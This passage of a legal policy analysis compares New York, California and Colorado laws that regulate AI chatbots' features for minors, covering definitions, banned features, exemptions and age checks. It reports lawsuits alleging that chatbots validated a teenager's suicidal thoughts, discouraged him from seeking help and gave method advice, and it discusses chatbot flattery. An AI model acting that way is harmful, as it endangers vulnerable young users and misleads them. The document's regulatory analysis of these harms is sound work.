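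These questions remain largely untested. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a May 2026 memo from a state business group, argued that the attorney general had not yet had a chance to enforce Article 47 and that legislators should wait to see how it worked.

### How the new definition changed

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S9051 in January 2026, after developing it with Attorney General Letitia James and the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes the bill as part of a shift from regulating AI developers, as New York had done in the RAISE Act, to regulating how people use AI. The bill's restrictions fit that description, but its definition is based on technology and doesn't mention use.

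The table compares three texts: the New York State Senate's January bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026); a second version with the same title; and the enacted text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026).

| | January version | Second version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the product | Advanced chatbot | Advanced chatbot | Covered AI companion |
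| Definition | Generative AI system with a natural language interface and "ongoing, adaptive responses" | Same | Same, plus any AI companion under the 2025 definition |
| Saying "I", "my" or "me" | Banned for minors | Allowed | Allowed |
| Flattery | Banned if the chatbot puts it before the user's safety | Banned | Banned |
| Lawsuits by injured users | Allowed | Removed | Removed |
| Customer service exemption | No limit on what the bot can discuss | Only if the bot cannot respond on other topics | Only if the bot cannot respond on other topics |
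| Exemption for efficiency, research and technical tools | None | None | Only if the bot cannot respond on other topics |
| Exemption for internal use | Companies and government agencies | Companies and government agencies | Business entities |

The term "covered AI companion" makes the law look narrower than it is. The Senate last amended the bill on June 1, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026). That version replaced "advanced chatbot" with "covered AI companion" but kept the original definition almost word for word. Press coverage followed the new name. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report, described a law on "companion chatbot behavior".

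A product is a covered AI companion if it generates its answers with AI, accepts ordinary language and adapts as the conversation continues. It does not have to simulate a relationship, remember anyone or ask about feelings. The enacted text adds that the term "includes but is not limited to" an AI companion, using the 2025 definition of that term without its exclusions. A product "primarily designed and marketed" for research can therefore no longer rely on its marketing to be excluded.

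### The twelve unsafe features

Article 48 bans operators from providing twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the statute.

| Banned feature | Possible example |
|---|---|
| (a) Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions | "I missed you today" |
| (b) Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure | "As your coach, I want you in bed by ten" |
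| (c) Presenting output as the chatbot's personal opinions or as emotional appeals | "I think the blue one suits you better" |
| (d) Flattery or sycophancy | "Nobody has ever asked me anything so clever" |
| (e) Raising the user's emotions without being asked | "You sound lonely tonight" |
| (f) Using health or personal information that the user gave over twelve hours ago or in an earlier session | "Is your asthma any better?" |
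| (g) Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | "There is a real me in here" |
| (h) Any other feature that the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors | Depends on the regulations |
| (i) Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Praise for skipping meals |
| (j) Encouraging secrecy, self-isolation or not seeking help | "Don't tell your parents about us" |
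| (k) Optimising engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails | Prolonging a chat that a safety rule should have ended |
| (l) Sexually explicit material | An explicit story |

Unprompted emotional questions are part of New York's 2025 definition of an AI companion, and feature (e) of Article 48 now bans them for minors. The ban also covers unprompted "content" about the user's emotions, so a company can no longer avoid regulation by replacing the questions with statements. If the company behind the virtual boyfriend removes the unprompted questions, it may fall outside Article 47, but it will have complied with only one of Article 48's twelve bans.

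Few people would defend the features in (i), (j) and (l), but several of the others are normal in chatbot conversation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the broad wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

One of two examples in the Forum's analysis *Back in the Chat* is a chatbot telling a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that" (reported in Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The Forum asked whether this is encouragement or banned flattery. Feature (a) seems a bigger problem for the operator, because pride is a human emotion.

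In the other example, a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be able to use what the child said to give a warning. Feature (f) supports this reading, since an allergy is information about physical health and the ban has no exception for safety. The chatbot could still tell every user that the bar contains peanuts, or ask about allergies each time. This kind of problem would be harder to work around if a teenager mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday and asked about the height of a bridge on Tuesday. The question is alarming because of the earlier conversation, and the ban also covers information about mental health.

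Feature (f) restricts the use of information, not its storage. Hochul described it more broadly at the signing, saying that chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law also doesn't define a "session", so opening a new chat ten minutes later might trigger the ban.

It is also unclear whether one bad answer breaks the law. Article 48 covers design features that produce a banned output "at any point" in an interaction. Brinsa reports the Future of Privacy Forum's concern that a single unexpected output could make an operator liable. An operator could reply that a single output is not a "design feature", but that argument would be weaker if the operator knew its model often flattered people and released it anyway.

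### Age checks and penalties

An operator in New York may provide the twelve features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. A covered minor is someone the operator actually knows to be under 18.

The Business Council objected that these conditions conflict, because the definition of a covered minor depends on actual knowledge while the other condition requires operators to check every user's age. The standards do differ, but the result is fairly clear. An operator that knows nothing about a user's age meets only the "covered minor" condition, so it is not allowed to provide the features. Adults in New York will get the children's version until they pass an age check.

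Article 48 refers to the age-check rules under Article 45, the state's law on addictive social media feeds. If no such rules are in effect, operators must check age with a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. They can accept a user's word only if the user says they are a minor. They must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. They must normally delete the information immediately after the check.

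Once an adult passes the age check, Article 48 no longer restricts any of the twelve features, including the promotion of self-harm. The company may also have avoided Article 47's requirements for reminders and crisis referrals by redesigning the virtual boyfriend to remove its questions, which would leave its adult users without the protection of either law.

Only the attorney general can enforce Article 48 directly. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to give up profits or destroy unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data". The text does not define a violation. If each banned message counted separately, 400 messages could cost up to $10 million:

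400 × $25,000 = $10,000,000.

The duty falls on the operator that provides the chatbot to users, so a shop that runs its own chatbot on OpenAI's model would be responsible for what the chatbot tells a child.

### Which products are exempt?

Article 48 exempts chatbots that operators provide solely for customer service, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". In both cases the chatbot must be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A separate exemption for a business's internal use and employee productivity does not have this condition.

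New York therefore exempts an airline's bot for rebooking flights only if the bot cannot also discuss a passenger's divorce, even if rebooking is its main purpose.

"Unable" is a hard standard for software built on a foundation model to meet. In Weissman and colleagues' experiment, written instructions failed to keep two models within a permitted medical role. If an operator had to show that nobody could coax its bot off topic, few such bots would qualify. A court might accept a bot that reliably refuses other topics in normal use, but the statute doesn't specify how reliable it must be.

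**A general assistant** such as ChatGPT meets the definition, and its public use is not exempt because it answers questions on any topic. It can still help a 15-year-old plan an essay, but if it says "I think your second draft is stronger", it may be presenting a personal opinion. If it remembers that the student's parents are divorcing, it is not allowed to use that fact in a later session. OpenAI would need a restricted mode for minors and for adults who have not passed an age check.

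A coding assistant could qualify as technical assistance if it discussed only code. Many coding assistants run on general models and will answer other questions, so their makers would have to block those answers or follow the twelve bans. Following the bans should be easier for a coding assistant than for a companion app. It can remember a student's project, which normally contains no health or personal information, and it can say "this function is faster" just as usefully as "I prefer this function". If a bank provided the same assistant only to its employees, it would be exempt whatever topics it discussed. A city government might not get that exemption, because the final version dropped government agencies, perhaps by oversight.

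**A homework tutor** has the most difficulty with Article 48, which has no exemption for education. An operator could call algebra lessons "research or technical assistance", but that is a strained reading. Without an exemption, a tutor that introduces itself as the student's teacher may be claiming a professional relationship or an authority role. If it plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson, it may be suggesting that it is a human character. If it tells a silent student that fractions can be frustrating, it may be raising emotions unprompted. If a student told it last week that they have dyslexia, it could not use that information. But the ban covers only information "acquired from the user", so a school could probably enter the same fact in the student's profile.

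None of this stops a minor from using an AI tutor. A program that explains long division, marks the answers and describes itself as software could comply. How much worse it would teach without memory or encouragement probably varies between students.

### Objections from industry

Technology and business groups argued that the law covers far more than companions. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wrote to the legislature on June 4 that the definition would cover AI tutors, language apps and research tools. It added that the bill could push teenagers towards foreign companion services outside US jurisdiction, and asked legislators to protect only children under 13. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, made a similar complaint, calling the law deeply flawed and saying that companies might have to restrict tutoring tools,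 homework help and coding assistants.

The Business Council warned that a shopping assistant could not say "I found three options for you", but legislators removed the ban on "I" before they passed the bill. CCIA also quoted wording about flattery from the bill's January version. The Business Council thought "How can I help you today?" might count as an emotional question, which seems unlikely because it does not ask about emotions. Its stronger example is a tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer", which is worded as an opinion. CCIA pointed out that the ban on encouraging users to "self-isolate" could cover basic public health advice. Read literally, the ban could apply to a chatbot that tells a teenager with flu to stay at home, although it would be unwise to prosecute such a case.

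Business groups' strongest complaint is that companies cannot easily tell in advance what they may do. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, described New York as set to become the first state to prohibit certain companion features for minors outright. California's SB 1119, signed a month earlier, generally requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour. In California, a company that tests its chatbot carefully can cite those tests, but New York's Article 48 contains no defence for an operator that took reasonable care.

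### Why supporters wanted a broad law

Supporters answer that general assistants can cause the same harm as companion apps. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that Bores acknowledged business opposition but said lawmakers had to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine. Raine's parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their teenage son's suicide. A law limited to products sold as companions would probably not have applied to ChatGPT.

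Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet for legislators, makes the argument more generally. It states that even more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companions, and argues that children who start with schoolwork and move to personal topics are more likely to treat the answers as advice from a trusted friend. When the bill passed, Common Sense Media (2026) warned of chatbots that can quickly turn from "a homework helper" into something sexual or even "a suicide coach". An exemption for any product labeled educational would still apply after that change.

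There is some evidence that young people use general assistants this way. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study from June 2026 in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The question named ChatGPT and Gemini alongside Character.AI. The figure measures how common such use is but not how often it does harm, and some of those young people may have received good advice.

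James and Gonzalez defended the bill in similar terms. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, James cited "overwhelming evidence" that chatbots expose too many children to inappropriate and dangerous content. At the signing, Gonzalez said the law put "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children". The New York conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also backed the bill while praising chatbots as "powerful learning supports". This suggests that at least one supporter expected useful AI tutors to remain available.

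These arguments justify covering ChatGPT, but not every restriction on it. The risk that a chatbot will encourage suicide is a good reason to ban features (i) and (j), but a much weaker reason to stop an AI tutor from remembering a student's dyslexia or a chatbot from remembering a user's allergy. Legislators could have kept the broad definition and allowed operators to use health information for safety or accessibility. The attorney general can add banned features by regulation and make rules to "effectuate and enforce" the article, but those powers probably don't include creating exceptions the legislature left out.

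### Free speech and a possible court challenge

Tech:NYC also says the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. FIRE, a free speech organisation, had earlier criticised another New York bill, S5668, which would hold companies liable for misleading or harmful chatbot output. FIRE argued that the government may not regulate chatbot speech on the grounds that it considers the speech misleading or harmful. The same reasoning would apply to much of Article 48.

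A challenger could rely on the narrow-tailoring test in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Protecting children from encouragement to kill themselves is plainly a compelling interest, and the ban on such encouragement is fairly precise. The bans on opinions and flattery would be harder to defend as narrow. Adults would also have to pass the age check before a chatbot could state a preference between two novels. New York could reply that *Chiles* did not concern chatbots and that Article 48 does not restrict verified adults.

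By early December 2026 there were no public reports of a lawsuit against S9051B, and Brinsa, writing a week after the signing, discussed a challenge only as a possibility. The text could still change without a lawsuit because, according to MultiState, New York governors can use "chapter amendments" to revise the language of laws after the legislature has adjourned.

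## California's two companion laws

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so the virtual boyfriend would still be covered if its company removed the unprompted questions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first law, SB 243, on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The second, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", uses the same definition but adds much heavier duties for chatbots that children use. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of those duties begin on July 1, 2027.

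### What SB 243 covers

AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This includes "exhibiting anthropomorphic features", meaning human-like traits, and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

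The statute does not define "social needs". Before the bill passed, the trade association TechNet asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview would meet a social need. It also asked whether a model that can draw on earlier queries is able to "sustain a relationship".

It is also unclear whether a chatbot needs a memory to qualify. "Including" often introduces examples. If it does here, a chatbot that forgets each conversation could still be a companion. The law firm ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025) says that a system is probably covered if it can show human-like qualities and hold a conversation of several turns. The firm's *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says the system must also be able to recall past interactions. If the second reading is right, an operator could take a chatbot out of the category by removing its memory.

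The duties in SB 243 are fairly light. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. They must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027 they must also report their crisis referrals to the state each year. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

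### The three exemptions

SB 243 exempts:

- a bot "used only for" customer service, technical assistance, internal research, a business's own operations, or productivity and analysis tied to source information;
- a video game bot that is limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on other topics; and
- a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, that does not sustain a relationship or produce output likely to elicit emotional responses.

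The word "only" makes the first exemption much narrower than it looks. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025) that a bot could mostly serve customers and still be a companion chatbot. Its examples include a shopping assistant that remembers preferences, a bank's bot that helps people manage stress about money, and a "study buddy" that encourages students to persist. The firm suggested that companies limit what their bots can do or document that the primary purpose is customer service. Limiting the bots seems safer, because the exemption doesn't mention a primary purpose.

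It is also unclear whose use counts. If a passenger tells the airline's rebooking bot about their divorce, the airline is still using the bot only for customer service, but the passenger is not. This question doesn't arise under New York's "unable to respond" condition. California's exemption for video game bots has a similar condition, but its customer service exemption does not, which suggests that the airline would not lose its exemption over an occasional stray conversation.

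### Does the definition cover ChatGPT?

Legislators originally had dedicated companion chatbots in mind. California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" with platforms such as Replika and Character.AI, which are "explicitly marketed as companion chatbots".

OpenAI could use this contrast to argue that SB 243 does not cover ChatGPT. Courts sometimes consult such documents when a statute is ambiguous, and "social needs" and "relationship" are both vague. The term "companion chatbot" also suggests something narrower than a program that many people use for practical tasks such as fixing spreadsheets. OpenAI could add that remembering a user's preference for short answers does not amount to a relationship.

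The argument that the law covers ChatGPT depends on the word "capable". ChatGPT can remember users and respond warmly, and some people use it for company. ZwillGen concluded that the law would cover many general-purpose models, because it applies whether or not the maker designed them to meet emotional needs. The exemption for productivity tools would not help OpenAI, since people use ChatGPT for many other things. Legislators also knew about the problem when they voted, since the same analysis quoted TechNet's complaint that the definition was "still overbroad" and included general-purpose models.

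The documents behind SB 1119 are inconsistent about what counts as a companion chatbot. In June 2026, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) described companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support, friendship or romance. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) stated that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". It cited their memory, emotional language and flattery, and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT can "act like a friend".

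The text of SB 1119 is better evidence than either analysis. It exempts employers that provide a companion chatbot only to their own staff. Few employers offer their staff a romantic chatbot, but many offer a general assistant, so the exemption would have little purpose if the definition excluded general assistants. The law is also named after Adam Raine, a teenager who used ChatGPT. A court would therefore probably hold that both laws cover ChatGPT, although what legislators believed in 2026 is weaker evidence of what they meant in 2025.

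By early December 2026, there were no public reports of a court filing that tested the definition. OpenAI faces many lawsuits over ChatGPT, but the best-known ones concern events before SB 243 took effect. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) described eight more that the attorneys general of eight states other than California filed on October 14. Their main allegation, that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a companion.

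### The Garcia and Raine cases

The attention of legislators shifted from companion apps to general assistants largely because of two deaths.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and, according to Built In, testified for SB 243 at several hearings. Character.AI fits the usual idea of a companion app, because it offered characters and the boy became attached to one. In May 2025 the judge rejected the company's First Amendment defence and let the case proceed on product liability grounds. The parties have since settled, so the case won't produce a final ruling on whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. Character.AI has barred users under 18.

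Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him advice on methods. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The next day, SB 243's author, Senator Steve Padilla, cited the case in a letter to colleagues that the California Senate (2025) published.

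A definition based on marketing would probably have covered only the Character.AI chatbot. Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, before Raine died, so its broad wording did not begin as a response to his death. But the lawsuit gave legislators a reason to refuse when TechNet asked them to exclude general assistants from the definition.

The Raine case is unresolved. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), a San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 other cases at the end of January 2026. The judge also paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In October, Bernard and Hendrix reported that lawyers expected four new suits to join the proceeding.

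### AB 1064 and the governor's veto

In 2025 the California legislature also passed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have banned companion chatbots for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or other serious harms (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025).

AB 1064 thus regulated chatbots by whether they could cause harm, a very demanding standard for a language model. A company could train its chatbot to discourage self-harm, test it on thousands of conversations, and still foresee that a determined teenager might get a harmful answer. On a strict reading, the company could not offer the chatbot to anyone under 18, however rare such answers were.

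Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243. He called the interactions it addressed "abhorrent" but warned that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. In the veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he argued that the state cannot prepare young people for a future full of AI by preventing them from using it. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill based on SB 243.

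Bauer-Kahan blamed industry lobbying. In her office's statement, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), she noted that OpenAI had announced erotica for ChatGPT less than 24 hours after the veto. The announcement makes it harder to describe ChatGPT as purely a productivity tool, but it does not show that AB 1064 was the right way to protect children, because OpenAI planned the feature only for verified adults.

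### What Adam's Law requires

Before SB 1119, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, proposed rival ballot initiatives. They merged the two proposals in January 2026 (Common Sense Media, 2026). Child safety groups objected to the merged measure and to how the two organisations had proposed it, and the sponsors halted the effort. Legislators then built on the measure's framework.

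SB 1119 takes its definition of a companion chatbot directly from SB 243. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text.

**Age.** Operators must determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong explain that app operators will mostly determine age by requesting an age signal, which phones and computers will generate from the age entered when someone sets up an account. If the signal doesn't establish the user's age, as often happens in a web browser, operators must use another reasonable method. The attorney general's draft rules would allow facial age estimation and identity documents, but not a user's unsupported claim about their age.

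Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risk that it will harm children physically, financially or psychologically, invade their privacy, or discriminate against them. The operator must record how it tested for these harms and take measures that reasonably reduce the risks.

**Default settings.** For children, operators must switch off push notifications and memory of past conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings, and only if the child's account is linked to theirs. Operators with effective safeguards may leave memory on for users aged 16 and 17.

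**Audits.** An independent auditor must check each product's compliance by January 1, 2029, or before launch if the product launches after that date, and every two years thereafter. Operators with annual revenue under $500 million, the same threshold as in SB 53, are exempt until 2032.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue under some parts of the law, but for emotional harm they must show serious distress.

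Unlike SB 243, SB 1119 exempts colleges that provide a chatbot exclusively for educational settings and organisations that provide one exclusively to their own personnel for work. These exemptions apply only to the new duties, so a college whose chatbot meets the definition would still need SB 243's suicide protocol. There is no similar exemption for high schools or for companies that sell homework tutors.

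An operator that excludes children avoids most of SB 1119's requirements. It only has to check ages and publicly describe how it does so. Character.AI could benefit from this if it keeps its ban on minors. The children whom the law protects would no longer be using the product, so this is not definitional evasion.

SB 1119 repeals SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break, apparently from January 1, 2027. The replacements do not begin until July 1. For those six months, the text requires operators to determine users' ages but requires almost none of the protections that depend on age. SB 243's suicide protocol will still apply to everyone.

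### How "reasonable measures" soften a broad definition

SB 1119 lists 14 behaviours that chatbots should not show to children. They include encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Several resemble New York's banned features, but California operators only have to take "reasonable measures" to prevent them.

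Suppose ChatGPT tells a 15-year-old that an ordinary essay is the best it has ever read. If OpenAI had trained the model to avoid flattery, tested the result and fixed the problems it found, that praise alone would probably not be a violation.

This makes it less of a problem if the law covers too many products. What is reasonable normally depends on the risk, so a maths tutor that rarely discusses feelings might need only a few tests and a crisis message, while an operator whose chatbot becomes a teenager's closest confidant would have to do much more. But neither operator can be certain in advance how much is enough, and they may find out from a lawsuit after a child has been harmed.

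SB 1119 also handles memory more flexibly than New York's Article 48. It exempts information necessary to keep a child safe or to enable user preferences, including in education. A chatbot could therefore use what a child said yesterday about a peanut allergy, and a tutor could probably keep adapting its lessons for a student with dyslexia.

One of the 14 items requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a device. This reverses the logic of federal medical device law, under which a company can often avoid regulation by making no medical claims. A company that makes no such claims in California has to take these measures.

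Other duties do not vary with the risk. The time limits, for example, are the same for a virtual friend and a general assistant, so a 17-year-old using ChatGPT for a history project would have to stop after two hours unless a parent had changed the setting. TechNet raised this objection, arguing that the rules had to suit "general productivity assistants" that teenagers use for school as well as products designed for companionship.

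### Support and opposition

OpenAI supported SB 1119 before it became law. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, backed the bill's rules on age, audits, parental controls and advertising, and presented ChatGPT for Teens, launched two weeks earlier, as an example of the same approach. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory". The company did not say that ChatGPT is legally a companion chatbot, but arguing in court that the law doesn't apply to ChatGPT would now be awkward.

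OpenAI also had commercial reasons to support the bill. It had already built many of the required features, and it can afford audits more easily than a small competitor. Gizmodo described reports that Altman had tried to reach Newsom before the vote, but it was unclear whether this affected the text.

Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations, and the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups. They objected to the cost of audits, the vague ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers and the risk of several lawsuits over one conversation. Legislators made substantial concessions between June and the final vote.

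| | Bill in late June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Independent audit | Every year | First by 2029, then usually every two years |
| Small operators | No delay for audits | No audits until 2032 |
| Flattery | "Excessively sycophantic" answers | Excessive praise "disproportionate to the context" |
| Punitive damages | Allowed | Removed |

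Over the summer, legislators also added and then removed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no "unreasonable risk" of harm to minors (CalMatters, 2026), but they did not narrow the definition.

Some child safety advocates thought the bill was too weak. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children, and the Children's Advocacy Institute asked California to borrow from New York's bill, which built on AB 1064. The final law restricts simulated romance, claims of a special bond with the child and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, but it does not ban a chatbot from acting as a child's friend.

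## Colorado and the states that cover every public chatbot

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, HB 26-1263, covers most AI systems that hold conversations with the public, whether or not they are companions, so it avoids the argument over "social needs". Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 29, 2026, and operators' duties begin on January 1, 2027. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed laws of the same kind, and Connecticut may have too.

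### Colorado's definition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarises the enacted law, which defines a "conversational artificial intelligence service" as an AI system that is "accessible to the general public" and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction through adaptive textual, visual, or aural communications". The word "adaptive", which was not in the bill the General Assembly first considered, probably excludes old customer service bots with fixed scripts.

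ChatGPT fits this definition much more easily than it fits California's. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT primarily completes tasks and that conversation is only how people give it instructions. A court would probably reject that argument for a general assistant but might accept it for a coding agent that takes a typed request and returns a finished program.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) contains proposed rules to clarify the state's law. Under this August draft, a chatbot is public even if users have to pay or sign in, but not if a company offers it only to its own staff.

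Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) lists the duties of chatbot operators. Operators must estimate users' ages, tell them they are talking to AI, refer people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and report to the state every year. For minors, they must also take measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and may not use rewards to increase engagement. The virtual boyfriend would remain covered even if its company removed its memory and its unprompted questions.

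### The exemptions

Because the definition is so broad, most disputes will probably be about the exemptions. The table lists four exemptions, with the factors the Department of Law would consider under the August draft.

| Exemption | What it covers | Factors in the draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow topic | Output "relating to a narrow and discrete topic" | Whether the output completes a bounded task, such as answering a billing question or booking an appointment |
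| Business use | Services "primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by business entities", for purposes such as productivity or research | Whether any consumer can use the interface, whom the marketing targets, and whether business functions shape the design |
| Video games | Chatbots that only discuss the game | Whether the dialogue is relevant to the gameplay or story, and whether the chatbot is the main or only part of the game |
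| Embedded features | Features of other software that are not designed for emotional companionship or dependence | Human-like traits, memory, flattery and the quality of safeguards |

The House version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* also exempted some shopping and customer service bots. The exemption probably remained after the Senate amended the bill, but its final wording may differ. An automated summary by the tracking site PolicyRisk may also predate the Senate's changes. It lists further exemptions for developer tools, internal business systems, some device features, dialogue at entertainment venues, and certain health care and school tools.

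The exemption for embedded features changed the most. As introduced, the bill exempted any chatbot that was a feature of other software, so a company could have avoided the law by building its companion chatbot into a calendar app. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* exempts a feature only if it is "not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction". The amendment also denies the exemption to features of social media platforms.

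Colorado therefore still relies partly on the companion category. A stand-alone chatbot is covered whether or not it is a companion, but coverage of a chatbot inside another product can depend on whether it is one. The draft factors resemble the definitions in New York and California. They include whether users can give the chatbot a name, gender or backstory, whether it recalls past conversations, and whether the company "failed to address sycophantic behavior".

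A company could also try to evade the law through the video game exemption, by adding a few puzzles to its virtual boyfriend and calling the result a dating game in which every conversation is part of the story. The draft rules partly address this, because they would count it against the company if the chatbot was the main component. But the department would weigh all the circumstances, so a company with an elaborate enough game might still qualify.

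### A shopping bot that chats about a bad day

Suppose a clothing shop has a chatbot called Bella in its app. Bella runs on a foundation model, remembers customers' sizes and helps them choose a coat. If a customer mentions a bad day, Bella replies sympathetically and will talk about it for as long as the customer likes.

The Future of Privacy Forum's letter *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) had asked Colorado to clarify the narrow-topic exemption. The draft does so only in part, because it describes individual outputs. Helping someone find a coat looks like a bounded task and discussing their bad day does not, but a single bot can do both.

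The draft also exempts menu-based and rule-based bots only if they cannot "engage in a dialogue or conversation related to suicidal ideation or self-harm". Read literally, that condition denies the exemption to a bot that responds to a suicidal customer with a crisis line number. A shop that wanted the exemption would then have a reason to make its bot ignore the customer's message. Regulators are very unlikely to have intended this, and an exception for crisis referrals would fix it.

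The company that supplies Bella might sell only to shops, but any shopper can talk to the bot. The business-use exemption seems better suited to software that a business's employees use, such as a tool for analysing sales.

The exemption for embedded features is probably the shop's best argument, since Bella is part of a shopping app and the shop designed it to sell clothes. Bella's name, memory and sympathy count against the shop, but only slightly if the bot doesn't flatter customers or encourage them to come back for comfort. The shop would probably lose this exemption if it offered Bella as a feature of a social media platform, even if the conversations were identical.

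**Customer service.** If the House's exemption survived, it might also cover Bella. But PolicyRisk describes the exemption as covering "transaction-only assistance", which would not include a long talk about a bad day.

If none of the exemptions applies, the shop must estimate its customers' ages and report to the state on its suicide protocol. Under the draft rules, it would also have to turn off Bella's memory for minors by default, even for details such as shoe size. The simplest solution is to have Bella politely decline personal conversations. This would not be definitional evasion, because it would remove most of the emotional risk.

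### "Technically feasible" and "reasonable" measures

Colorado's law requires operators to protect minors by taking "technically feasible measures" against sexual content and "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support.

The draft rules explain how the department would judge each standard. For technical feasibility, it would consider whether other companies already use a safeguard, whether suitable technology is on the market, and whether the operator tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors. An operator that rejected a measure should have documents showing that it tested the measure and considered alternatives.

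Those alternatives include "choosing not to deploy" the chatbot. This could make the standard very strict, since not releasing a product is always technically feasible. But it is only one factor, and the department would presumably reserve it for serious risks that an operator could not otherwise reduce.
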